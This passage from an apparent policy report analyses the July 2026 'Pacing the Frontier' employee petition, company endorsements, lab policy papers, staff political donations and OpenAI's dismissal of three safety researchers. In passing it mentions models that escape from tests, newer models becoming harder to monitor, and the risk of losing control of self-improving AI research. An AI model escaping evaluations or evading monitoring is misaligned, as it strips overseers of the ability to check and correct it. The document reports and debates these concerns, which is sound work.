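The Google figure is the least reliable. The staff number, 10,219, looks like an estimate for Google DeepMind alone, because Google as a whole employs far more people. But the signers include people from elsewhere in Google, such as a security officer at Google Cloud, so the share of Google DeepMind staff who signed is probably lower than 1.9 percent.

The difference between Anthropic and OpenAI is harder to dismiss, because the estimates would have to be off by a factor of three to explain it. Anthropic may have more employees who worry about self-improving AI, or its staff may have felt safer signing because their chief executive had signed. The organizers may also have had more friends there. Even at Anthropic, about nine in ten employees had not signed by that evening, and many of them may not have heard of the petition.

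The July request had 330 signers from OpenAI, compared with five for the red lines call at its launch and four for the superintelligence statement. This increase does not show that support for binding limits had grown at the same rate, because the July request was much milder, OpenAI approved of it, and the breach had just happened. A foreign ministry can take the 330 names as evidence that many OpenAI employees want the option to slow down, but only four had publicly supported a ban.

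On the first day, 267 of the 1,134 signers were anonymous, or just under a quarter, compared with about half of those on the February letter. Employees may have thought that a request to Washington was safer than a demand on their managers. The two groups are different, though, since the February signers came mostly from Google and included nobody from Anthropic.

### Senior signers and missing companies

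Senior staff were overrepresented among the signatories. Those from OpenAI included chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, chief research officer Mark Chen and head of safety Saachi Jain. Dario Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders signed, as did Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, and Meta's chief scientist for AI, Shengjia Zhao. Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to found Safe Superintelligence, also signed. Altman and Demis Hassabis are not on the first day's list.

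Dean Ball had criticized the call to prohibit superintelligence in 2025. By July 2026 he was OpenAI's head of strategic futures, and he signed. He wrote that he did not know whether AI development would ever need to slow down, but that having no plan for slowing it "would be negligent". Wanting such a plan is consistent with opposing a ban.

Nobody on the first day's list gave xAI, by then part of SpaceX, as their employer. Mowshowitz called it the only company conspicuously missing. Two years earlier, xAI's head of legal had signed the letter in favour of SB 1047, and Elon Musk had supported the bill. The absence is weak evidence about xAI's position because it could reflect fear of the employer, a lack of people recruiting signatories inside the company or the departure of people who might have signed.

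### The endorsements and the dissent reading

Three facts make it hard to treat "Pacing the Frontier" as a staff revolt.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it as companies within about a day. OpenAI said AI might one day accelerate so much that "the world will need to pace the rate of AI advancement", and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic said its own research pointed to the same need.

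Amodei also signed, so the 532 other signers from Anthropic were publicly agreeing with their chief executive, much as staff at three companies had done when they signed the extinction statement in 2023.

On 29 July, Altman told reporters on Capitol Hill that OpenAI had helped to shape the petition's language. He also said he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials and thought it was "in everyone's interest". Altman had a reason to exaggerate OpenAI's part in a popular petition, and "shape" could mean anything from drafting the request to changing a word. But if the company influenced the wording, its employees' signatures are not independent evidence of what they would have asked for on their own.

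The company reading was therefore correct for these two companies, as long as it was applied only to what the petition requested. Both said they would support work on the tools, but neither promised to obey a limit once the tools existed or said what limit it would accept. The endorsements committed them to no spending, so they were weak evidence of the companies' intentions. They would have been more convincing if either company had offered to let foreign inspectors test a verification method in its data centres.

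The signatures look more like dissent at Meta. On the day Zhao signed, Mark Zuckerberg complained that his rivals' discussion of AI was "overwhelmingly filled with doom" and said that tightly controlling the technology would mean "abandoning our values", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Even so, Meta's chief scientist and its director of alignment signed under their own names, so the company evidently tolerated some disagreement.

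Google gave no endorsement at the time, but Stephanie Chan, a research scientist there, noted in her comment that Hassabis had publicly supported the ability to slow down. Hassabis had also proposed a body that would review models before their release.

Critics saw the signatures as strategy. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote of the leaders who signed: "It is their company. They could just stop." The signers address this objection in the petition, saying that competition penalizes anyone who slows down alone. OpenAI's pause after the breach shows that a company can stop for a short time, but not that it could stop for a year while its competitors continued.

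Other critics repeated the charge of regulatory capture. A limit on the most advanced models would hold back the leaders first, which is a point against the charge, but it would also make them harder to overtake. The companies also had a more immediate reason to want agreed procedures, because the Trump administration had suspended two of Anthropic's models for several weeks that summer and made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. A company in that position might want a predictable system for commercial reasons and also be sincerely worried about the danger.

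The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American laboratories paced themselves. This is a good objection to a slowdown in the United States alone, but the signers had expected the same problem and so had asked for an international effort.

### Signers who went further than the text

The public comments are more informative than the signatures, because comments were optional and the companies had not agreed on their wording. On the first day, 70 of the 1,134 signers left a comment.

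Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was "locked in a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and that people must coordinate to slow down if they want to survive. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, thought the world might soon urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or "an indefinite ban on AI development". David Clyde, who works on the early stages of training OpenAI's models, feared every future he could see without a negotiated slowdown soon. OpenAI had endorsed none of this, and its statement referred to "some point in the future" and did not mention a ban.

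Some signers criticized the industry's conduct more directly. Swante Scholz, a Google employee, wrote, "I worry my company is contributing to AI race dynamics". Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted binding regulation immediately. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, an operations manager at Anthropic, called building machines smarter than people without knowing how to control them "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do".

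Nicholas Joseph, who leads the first stage of training for Anthropic's models, wrote more calmly and gave better evidence. He said the models were doing more of the work each month, including designing and analysing experiments, and had greatly sped up his team's progress. He did not know where the trend would end. A reader abroad learns more from this than from general alarm, because Joseph was describing what he saw in his own job. His account also matched Anthropic's public statements, so it was safe for him to give.

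Other signers wanted less than Gao or Carroll. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer, a Google researcher, warned that pacing "could do more harm than good" if governments did it carelessly, but signed because he preferred a planned attempt to an improvised one. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his endorsement conflicted because he opposed regulatory capture and did not trust governments with such powerful technology.

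They also disagreed about China. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, wanted the United States to "maintain its edge" and not slow down while competitors advanced. Michael Thiessen, a Google engineer, wrote that China had shown it wanted to collaborate on safety and that Americans should work with it. A Chinese official could quote either of them as representative of American AI staff.

The list therefore cannot distinguish signatories who were loyal to the company's position from those who wanted much more. Chen, who helps run OpenAI's research, signed the same text as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, the three safety researchers the company dismissed that October. The 2023 extinction statement had the same limitation, since both Altman and Daniel Kokotajlo signed it.

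### Whether the organizers softened the text

Nate Soares of MIRI criticized the petition clause by clause and concluded that it was "still softpedaling". He was glad it existed and praised the sentence about losing control of automated research, but he objected to the opening, which says a better future is "not guaranteed". He argued that experts disagree about whether the chance of disaster is small or overwhelming, and that engineers who disagreed that way about a bridge would close it at once.

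Soares also thought that the phrase "address emerging risks" was ambiguous. A signer might mean that future systems could wipe out humanity, while a politician might take it to mean that models sometimes escape from tests and companies need time to fix the problem. He thought the references to security measures and oversight made the danger sound manageable by ordinary methods, though neither would do much to restrain a superintelligent system that was improving itself. He would have written that society may need "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control".

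Mowshowitz agreed that Soares's sentence was better, but he defended the published version. He thought the ambiguity was deliberate, and that many people would not have signed if it had used the word "stop". Soares read the reference to existing work on monitoring new models as an attempt to look in control, but Mowshowitz thought it was aimed at the White House, since it presented the request as a continuation of current policy.

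Neither of them showed that the companies had weakened an earlier draft, and no earlier draft is public. Soares assumed that communications teams had fought over the wording, which fits Altman's remark. If so, the text is a fairly good guide to what OpenAI was willing to support in public, but not to the strongest statement its employees would have signed. Gao's and Carroll's comments show that some would have gone much further, though not how many.

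### Anthropic's paper on leading China

While employees were preparing to ask for international tools, their companies were asking the US government for other things, some of which would make those tools harder to obtain.

In May 2026, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) described two possible futures. In the first, the United States tightens its controls on chips and its best models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's by 2028. In the second, it leaves loopholes open, Chinese laboratories catch up and the Communist Party gains the means to automate repression. As in its Senate testimony, Anthropic wanted tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. It also wanted the government to stop chip smuggling, block Chinese companies from using foreign data centres and act against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the output of a better one. Anthropic accused Chinese laboratories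 of doing this on a large scale through thousands of fraudulent accounts.

The company said it supported dialogue with Chinese experts on AI safety, and that such talks would go best "when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage". It also argued that a close race would make companies on both sides release models too early, whereas a comfortable lead would give democracies time to set rules.

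This reasoning is compatible with the petition. If only a few companies in allied countries could build the most advanced models, fewer parties would have to agree to slow down, and the leader could wait without losing its lead. But the same policy makes it harder to recruit China, whose agreement matters most. Beijing would have to join an effort to pace AI while one of the effort's main American supporters campaigned to keep China a year or two behind, and any agreed pace might make that gap permanent. Under the classification used earlier, Anthropic asked for a policy that makes the measure harder to achieve, but did not oppose the measure itself.

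The conflict over automated research itself is sharper. Anthropic wrote in the May paper that more chips allow more experiments, which lead to better algorithms, and that this process would speed up as "frontier models will help build their own successors". It presented the result as a durable American lead. Ten weeks later, Amodei signed a petition that treated the same process as a reason to develop ways to slow it down. Both descriptions may be accurate, but a government that had accepted the first would be reluctant to give up its lead when asked to consider the second.

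*Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of the American newsletter ChinAI, accused the company of being more confident in its beliefs about the rivalry than the facts justified. Readers in China had their own objections.

### Anthropic's report on self-improving AI

Anthropic's report of 4 June, *When AI Builds Itself*, was much closer to the petition. Marina Favaro and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who wrote it, said Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its codebase (Nolan, 2026). The company argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow or "temporarily pause" the most advanced AI development (Scientific American, *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). Favaro and Clark both signed the petition in July.

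The report went further than the petition by using the word "pause", but it was also more explicit about the difficulties. The company said a meaningful slowdown would need several well-funded laboratories in several countries to agree. It added that everyone could end up less safe if a slowdown merely let "the least cautious actors catch up technologically" (quoted by longform.social).

Nolan described Anthropic as urging an industrywide pause, but the company had called only for the option to pause. Nolan also pointed out that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. A warning that its product may soon improve itself could attract some investors and frighten others, so the timing does not show why Anthropic issued it.

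Sceptics questioned both the danger and the proposed remedy. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) disputed that self-improving software would lead to an autonomous, all-powerful system. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* called the proposal an extremely complex form of arms control and doubted that the race could slow down.

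This report does not conflict with the petition. Anthropic had published the central idea almost eight weeks before its employees signed, so a careful reader would have learned little new about the company from their signatures.

### OpenAI's blueprint for federal law

OpenAI published its own proposals, *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI*, in early June 2026. The company asked Congress to build a national law on the state laws that California, New York and Illinois had passed. It also wanted a stronger role for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests advanced models.

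Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examined the blueprint provision by provision. OpenAI now supported a mandatory federal evaluation before the release of the most capable models, whereas in 2025 it had offered only voluntary testing. It also wanted yearly outside audits. But under the blueprint, CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway. The federal law would also override state laws on the same risks.

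Khan warned that Congress could cancel the state laws quickly, while federal testing methods would take years to develop. Many of OpenAI's requirements depended on measurements that did not exist, including an agreed way to measure how far AI had begun to improve itself. OpenAI wanted CAISI to develop these measurements urgently with help from the companies, and Khan saw a risk that the companies would define what counted as dangerous.

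Much of this supports the petition. Controlling the pace of automated research requires measuring it, and OpenAI said that decisions about the pace of AI should be made democratically, not by any one laboratory. It also asked for legal certainty so that developers could cooperate on safety. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed in July, named antitrust law as one obstacle to a coordinated slowdown.

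The conflict is over who could block a model's release. A regulator without that power could measure the pace of AI but not set it. Anthropic took the opposite position eight days later, proposing a system like aviation safety in which the government could block a dangerous model or reverse its release. A foreign government trying to judge how far each company would accept pacing could learn more from this difference than from the companies' nearly identical endorsements.

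OpenAI was also vague about whether China could take part. It proposed that "democratic nations" develop compatible rules and asked for stronger export controls. In July its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), described the goal in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* as a "US-led global AI framework" built on democratic values. Lehane also cited Altman's proposal for an American-led forum that would set standards and make AI available to countries that joined and followed the rules. Such a forum could host the work the petition asked for, but China would be joining an institution that its rival had designed and led.

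### The argument over Chinese open models

Just before the petition appeared, the industry was arguing about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The Chinese company Moonshot had released Kimi K3, a free model that rivalled the best American ones, and the Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models.

OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell access to closed models, had both warned about cheaper Chinese competitors. Semafor's *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI* (2026) quotes an OpenAI executive who warned of a "dystopian hellscape" dominated by Chinese open-source technology. Closed-model companies stood to gain from restrictions, and Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics, including administration adviser David Sacks, saw a risk of regulatory capture.

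Neither company then supported a ban. On 24 July, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and many other companies published a letter in defence of open models, and OpenAI added its name later. Forlini's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had told journalists the day before that "having more models is a good thing". Anthropic did not sign, but Amodei wrote on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open models. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), he acknowledged that a ban would protect Anthropic from competition but said this had never been his aim.

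Open models make pacing difficult because other people can keep improving them after release, whatever the developer has agreed to. A warning about them is therefore consistent with the petition. Treating the danger as Chinese is less consistent, since it suggests restricting China instead of negotiating with it. OpenAI's support for the open letter reflects a different position. Someone could defend open models today and still want a way to limit far more advanced ones, but OpenAI did not explain where it would draw that line.

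Amodei was clearer in Anthropic's statement of 27 July, which asked governments to test all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to stop large-scale distillation, and to keep powerful chips "out of authoritarian hands". Testing every model by the same standard is the kind of tool the petition's signers wanted, and China could adopt it too. The demand about chips was aimed largely at China, and Amodei repeated it the day before he signed a request for an international effort.

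## July to October 2026: staff donations, internal protest and dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI and hundreds of its employees publicly agreed on the petition "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026, but they were divided over election spending. About two weeks before the petition appeared, WIRED reported that OpenAI employees were donating to a super PAC intended partly to counter one that the company's president, Greg Brockman, had funded.

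### Leading the Future

The super PAC Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges. Its main backers were the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway, and Brockman and his wife, Anna. Fortune (2025) reported that Zac Moffatt, a Republican consultant, and Josh Vlasto, a former aide to Democratic politicians, would run it, and that it would start in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio.

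The group set out to elect candidates friendly to the AI industry and defeat those who wanted stricter rules or a halt to new data centres. In 2025 it and an affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, ran a $10 million campaign for federal preemption of state AI laws. OpenAI had also requested preemption that year.

Leading the Future also used fear of China. Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* cites the journalist Taylor Lorenz, who found that a campaign linked to the group was paying influencers to spread anti-China messages. The agency that ran the campaign told Lorenz it reported directly to Vlasto. Transformer does not suggest that Brockman chose these messages or knew about them. But an official in Beijing who learned that OpenAI's president had given the group $25 million would have reason to doubt the company's later support for an international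 effort.

Leading the Future's main target was Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member running for Congress. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law that requires frontier AI companies to meet safety and reporting standards. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) puts the spending against Bores at $8.2 million, more than a quarter of the $28.4 million that the group and its affiliates had spent by mid-October. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June to Micah Lasher, who has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Leading the Future endorsed the RAISE Act after spending against its sponsor, so Bores's defeat did little to weaken the policy.

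### The company, its president and its policy staff

OpenAI denies that Leading the Future is its super PAC. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, published on 1 June 2026, the company said it had never given money to a super PAC, a candidate or a campaign. It said the Brockmans supported Leading the Future "in a personal capacity", and that OpenAI did not direct the group's activities and had no visibility into its operations. It added that no outside political group represented the company's views.

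OpenAI had already told its staff why it would not fund such groups. When Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to a group campaigning for more AI regulation, OpenAI's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, wrote in a memo that OpenAI would not do the same. Gold reports in *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs* that Lehane wanted the company to keep control of its political spending.

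The Brockmans gave their $25 million in two equal gifts from their own money. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that they gave a combined $50 million to Leading the Future and MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump. That total is easy to confuse with the $50 million that Leading the Future said the couple had promised it alone.

OpenAI described its president's donation as personal, as petitions describe an engineer's signature, but that disclaimer is less convincing for someone who helps run the company.

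The role of OpenAI's policy staff is harder to establish. The company says Lehane "was consulted" when others were setting up the super PAC and has no current involvement. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, says he took part in early conversations about founding it. Transformer reports that people in AI policy circles believe Lehane picked Vlasto to help lead the group. Neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this when Transformer asked.

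Nathan Leamer, executive director of Build American AI, told Transformer in May that OpenAI was one of four entities funding his project. He later wrote that "the corporate funders all have a say". Leading the Future replied that neither it nor its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI, and OpenAI said neither the company nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI. Leamer may have been using "OpenAI" to mean Brockman, since he also said Leading the Future funded his organization. If someone inside the operation could confuse the company with Brockman, a reader abroad could easily do the same.

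Transformer has a funding link to Anthropic, which gives it an interest in this story, but it printed the denials and quoted Leamer's messages directly. OpenAI's account of the money is probably right. The company's 1 June post did not mention that Lehane had advised on creating the group, but a spokesperson acknowledged this to Transformer.

### Staff donations in the election filings

The rival super PAC that OpenAI employees supported, Guardrails Alliance, backs candidates who favour tighter safety rules for frontier AI companies. Fearn (2026), in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*, reports that seven current employees gave it more than $215,000. Mission Local went through federal filings from January 2025 to June 2026 and found these gifts from OpenAI staff to Guardrails Alliance and other recipients on the same side:

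| Recipient | Donors from OpenAI | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails Alliance | 2 | $205,000 |
| Dream NYC, a committee supporting Bores | 1 | $200,000 |
| Alex Bores's campaign | 16 | $86,000 |
| Scott Wiener's campaign for Congress | 17 | $93,000 |

The gifts total $584,000, a little over 2 percent of what the Brockmans gave Leading the Future. Two or three people gave about 70 percent of the $584,000. One was Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer who gave the $200,000 to Dream NYC. He told WIRED that he had spent four years at OpenAI researching how to reduce the harm AI might do to society, and feared the research would be wasted without rules that held companies accountable.

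Between 17 and 41 OpenAI employees appear in these figures as donors. The lower number allows for people who gave to more than one recipient, as some probably did. The higher number applies if nobody did and the other five Guardrails Alliance donors are included. Mission Local doesn't give OpenAI's total staff, but based on Andrew Trask's rough LinkedIn estimate of 10,473 people, the donors were 0.2 to 0.4 percent of the company, and about 3.3 percent signed "Pacing the Frontier". The true share of donors may be higher because campaigns do not have to name people who give $200 or less.

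These donations are much better evidence of disagreement than the July signatures because they cost the donors money. Larger donors also have to give their names and employers, whereas petition signers could stay anonymous. The donors were directly opposing OpenAI's president and, in Wiener's case, funding the author of a bill that OpenAI had opposed.

The donors' sacrifice is still easy to exaggerate. Some employees of the leading AI companies are very rich or soon will be, and $200,000 may be a small part of their wealth. OpenAI says its employees are free to donate. Zhao Li, a political scientist at New York University, told Mission Local that these workers have talents that are hard to replace and "presumably have job security", so they may have risked less at work than an ordinary employee who gave money to oppose a company president.

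The donations are better evidence of the employees' views on American AI policy than of their views on a treaty. Bores and Wiener had both written state AI safety laws, and someone could support those laws while wanting the United States to stay well ahead of China. A foreign ministry can conclude that a few dozen OpenAI employees want binding domestic rules enough to donate to politicians who write them, but not that they would accept international inspectors in OpenAI's data centres.

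Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to Public First, a super PAC that supports candidates in favour of AI safeguards. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave it more than $2 million in the second quarter. Mission Local traces $2.2 million to five Anthropic employees. One of them, Nicholas Joseph, had described in "Pacing the Frontier" how much AI was speeding up his team's work. His donation makes it more credible that the comment was his own opinion, but it is not evidence of dissent, because his chief executive gave to the same group.

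Google DeepMind employees gave at least $320,000 to federal races. One engineer, Kate Woolverton, gave $250,000 of that to Public First.

The strategy reading does not easily explain the OpenAI donations. It gives employees little reason to spend their own money supporting a candidate whom the super PAC of OpenAI's president was spending millions to defeat. A sceptic could reply that the company gains by having friends on both sides, but OpenAI got no credit for the staff donations and a good deal of bad publicity from the conflict, which makes that explanation unconvincing.

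### The protest over Brockman's pledge

Leading the Future had said the Brockmans would pay $25 million in 2025 and another $25 million in 2026. In February 2026 it told the New York Times to expect the second payment by the end of March. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) notes that the money did not arrive in the first or second quarter.

By then, staff were objecting to the group in internal discussions. An employee told Transformer that staff pressed Lehane at a tense meeting in May to explain OpenAI's connection with the group. They also complained about the company's own policy work, including its support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability.

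On 1 June OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, previewed the company's post on political advocacy for staff, according to *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), which drew on internal Slack messages. Some employees were pleased. Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher, welcomed the post and said he disliked much of what he had heard about Leading the Future. Shantanu Jain, a technical researcher, was glad to have something to show congressional staff who thought the group spoke for OpenAI.

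The dispute continued after the post. Emarat Al Youm's *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك* (2026), an Arabic summary of the leaked messages, describes widespread anger among engineers and researchers. They warned managers that Brockman's involvement was damaging OpenAI's reputation and could drive talented people to competitors such as Anthropic, which they saw as stricter about safety.

Brockman answered on Slack about ten days after the post. He wrote that he felt "terrible" that the group kept reflecting on the company and had become such a distraction for people there. According to Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, he also said he had been thinking hard about "how to turn the ship on it". He wrote that he and his wife had given $25 million and had "no plans to donate more at this time". He did not say that he had changed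 his mind about AI regulation or rule out later donations. The decision became public only on 30 September, when the New York Times reported the message.

Staff pressure almost certainly contributed, since Brockman mentioned the effect on people at the company. Guardrails Alliance also credited pressure from inside and outside OpenAI, although it had an interest in advertising a victory. But the second payment was late before the May meeting, so either staff had been objecting for some time or Brockman had begun to hesitate for other reasons.

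He may have had several reasons. In a May interview he said he did not agree with everything Leading the Future spent money on. The public was turning against AI and data centres, which made any association with the group embarrassing. OpenAI's policy was also moving away from the group's original aims. In the weeks after staff complained about the Illinois liability bill, the company stopped supporting it and endorsed SB 315, a much stronger safety bill.

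Some events that reporters later connected with the decision happened too late to have caused it. OpenAI disclosed the breach at Hugging Face in July, and Democratic campaign workers urged their party to refuse Leading the Future's money in September. These events may explain why Brockman didn't reconsider. Other donors, who did not have to satisfy OpenAI's staff, also lost interest. Hashim and Irwin found that the group reported no new donations from July to September, and that Conway regretted donating.

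The withdrawal suggests that employees can influence a frontier company's leaders, particularly when they can easily find work at a competitor. This weakens one expectation of the dissent reading, that signers can secure almost nothing from their employers. However, the donation they helped to stop was private. The change of position on the Illinois bill is more relevant to a foreign government because it concerned the company's own lobbying, but only its timing connects it to the staff's complaints.

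OpenAI's stated policy kept changing. In September, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do, and promised to support state laws until Congress acted, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. The company still pursued the rest of its political agenda. Yildirim, citing Axios, reports that OpenAI was backing a new organization to head off future bans on data centres. An employee who objected to Leading the Future's campaign against safety rules might well support that effort.

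### The October dismissals

On 1 October, the day after the news about Brockman's pledge, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, an AI risk evaluation nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. The three credit Wang with coining the term "pacing" in the sense later used in "Pacing the Frontier", according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

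OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that an investigation had uncovered a "pattern of misconduct". It told NPR that each had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes the company as saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". A research leader wrote in an internal memo that OpenAI did not dismiss people for raising concerns. In the same memo, the leader praised the three researchers' contributions to safety and agreed with their recommendations, which included giving outside auditors a place inside the company.

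The researchers denied mishandling information. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was dismissed for the way he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. By his account, the company told him this verbally, not in writing (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). In a post that NPR quotes, he added that OpenAI gave no other reasons.

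In a final call, OpenAI told Balesni that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organizations. He said he had never shared the company's intellectual property. The three wrote in their joint letter that he had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Balesni called the stated reason a pretext and believed the company had put its near-term interests before safety.

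OpenAI gave Wang a different reason, that she had accessed an executive's email. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), Wang said the company had given her access for recruiting and had not acted on her request to remove it when she no longer needed it. She said she opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive within minutes. All three also denied leaking information to a news site about OpenAI's newest models becoming harder to monitor.

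Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. OpenAI has not published the policies it says the researchers broke or described what each of them did, although employers are often reluctant to give such details. The researchers described particular events, but they have an obvious interest in how they are judged. METR declined to comment. A foreign government should therefore not treat the dismissals as proof that OpenAI punishes dissent, or the company's denial as settling the question.

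OpenAI is unlikely to have dismissed the three for signing "Pacing the Frontier", which more than 300 of their colleagues also signed and OpenAI had endorsed. CNBC noted that the three had also posted on X in September about pacing or safety, but the posts alone would not explain the dismissals, because hundreds of employees had publicly supported the same idea by then.

The dismissals are more relevant to employees who talk to outsiders, as Korbak and Balesni did. A foreign ministry that hopes to learn from company researchers, perhaps through track-two dialogue, needs them to speak freely. If Korbak lost his job for how he communicated with an evaluator that OpenAI had brought in, researchers would have good reason to say very little to Chinese scientists. If OpenAI's account is correct, researchers could still discuss the dangers in general terms, as long as they protected confidential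 information.

Either way, employees may become more cautious, because they don't know exactly what their former colleagues did wrong. The three researchers said this was already happening, though they were no longer at the company to observe it. If fewer OpenAI employees sign the next critical statement, a reader abroad won't know whether they have become less worried about AI or are afraid of losing their jobs.

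### Coverage in other countries

News organizations outside the United States covered both disputes. Emarat Al Youm, a daily newspaper in the United Arab Emirates, reported the protest over Brockman's money within three days of the leak. Its headline said that OpenAI's president had yielded to employee pressure for fear of losing talent to Anthropic. The article is a clear example of the dissent reading, since it called the protest a revolt and said it showed deep division within the company.

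Canadian and Indian outlets covered the dismissals. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, put the researchers' accusation and the company's denial in its headline. *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers Over 'Breach Of Trust'* (Pandey, 2026), in India's Free Press Journal, also gave both accounts and linked the dispute to the need for independent oversight.

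This coverage shows that the information was available abroad, but not that any government acted on it. Emarat Al Youm's article was only a few paragraphs long. It described the $50 million as Brockman's own commitment but left out OpenAI's statement that he had acted in a personal capacity and the fact that the second payment was already months late when he announced his decision.

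## June to December 2026: how Chinese and European observers read the calls

Chinese institutions that responded to American calls for restraint in 2026 paid little attention to employees. Between June and September, a university research centre, an account linked to the state broadcaster, two ministries and a state newspaper wrote about Anthropic, OpenAI and the chief executives, and judged them mainly by their conduct. A technology blogger gave employees much more attention.

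### Anthropic's June report and its share sale

On 4 June, Anthropic published a report arguing for the option to slow or pause AI development. Within two weeks, Yao Xu and four colleagues at Fudan University's centre for AI governance published a long reply on the messaging service WeChat. The English version is Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). They discuss the company and its executives, and interpret Anthropic's call as a strategic move.

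The researchers first point to the timing. A funding round had just valued Anthropic at $965 billion. On 1 June it filed a confidential draft for a share sale, and three days later it issued its warning. The researchers think a reputation for safety is the company's main selling point, so strengthening it at that moment made commercial sense. They also argue that the figures Anthropic gave as signs of danger, such as the share of its code that its model Claude writes, show investors how good the product is.

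These observers also find it suspicious that Amodei did not sign the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause. This is weak evidence, because the letter asked laboratories to immediately stop training their largest models, while Anthropic in 2026 asked for an option that would depend on its competitors, including Chinese ones, acting too.

Anthropic's conduct supports them better. The company released two powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, five days after its warning. The Financial Times had reported that six Anthropic engineers were helping the US National Security Agency use the company's Mythos system and design offensive cyber operations. A Chinese official has good reason to give that work more weight than several hundred signatures.

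Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is hard to explain as strategy. The company refused to drop its restrictions on military use and said the government's retaliation could cost it billions of dollars in revenue. The Fudan researchers treat the episode as image-building, but it seems unlikely that a company would risk that much revenue for its image. Then on 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreigners' access to the two new models, and the company withdrew them from all customers. The researchers joke that perhaps President Trump and his commerce secretary had read the pause proposal closely. If Anthropic's warnings did encourage the order, they damaged the company just as it was preparing to sell shares.

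Much of the Fudan argument comes from Americans. The researchers quote David Sacks, Yann LeCun and several industry analysts who doubted Anthropic's motives or its evidence. The Fudan researchers' view that the calls are strategic therefore does not independently confirm the same view in Washington.

### The July petition in the Chinese press

The business and technology site Huxiu republished a blogger's article on "Pacing the Frontier" the morning after the petition appeared. Huxiu's title, *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), means roughly "More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI and Anthropic jointly demand that AI hit the brakes". The article is more careful than its title, explaining that the signers wanted to build the brakes first and decide later whether to use them, and that they left open what would trigger a slowdown and who would enforce it.

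The blogger counted the signers by employer, named the senior ones, and noted that signers had to prove their employment with a company email address or a document such as a badge. The article says about one in four Anthropic employees signed, which is far too high. The rough estimate made in the United States that day was one in ten.

The blogger applies the company reading to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, presenting all three as agreed on the need for brakes. The article describes insiders asking the government to step in and their bosses following, but that order is doubtful because Amodei was among the signers and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the text. The blogger applies the dissent reading to Meta, contrasting Mark Zuckerberg's attack on doom-mongering with his chief scientist's signature. The blogger mentions the strategy reading but does not adopt it, reporting that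 someone on an American online forum asked whether the companies wanted to change the rules because Chinese models were catching up.

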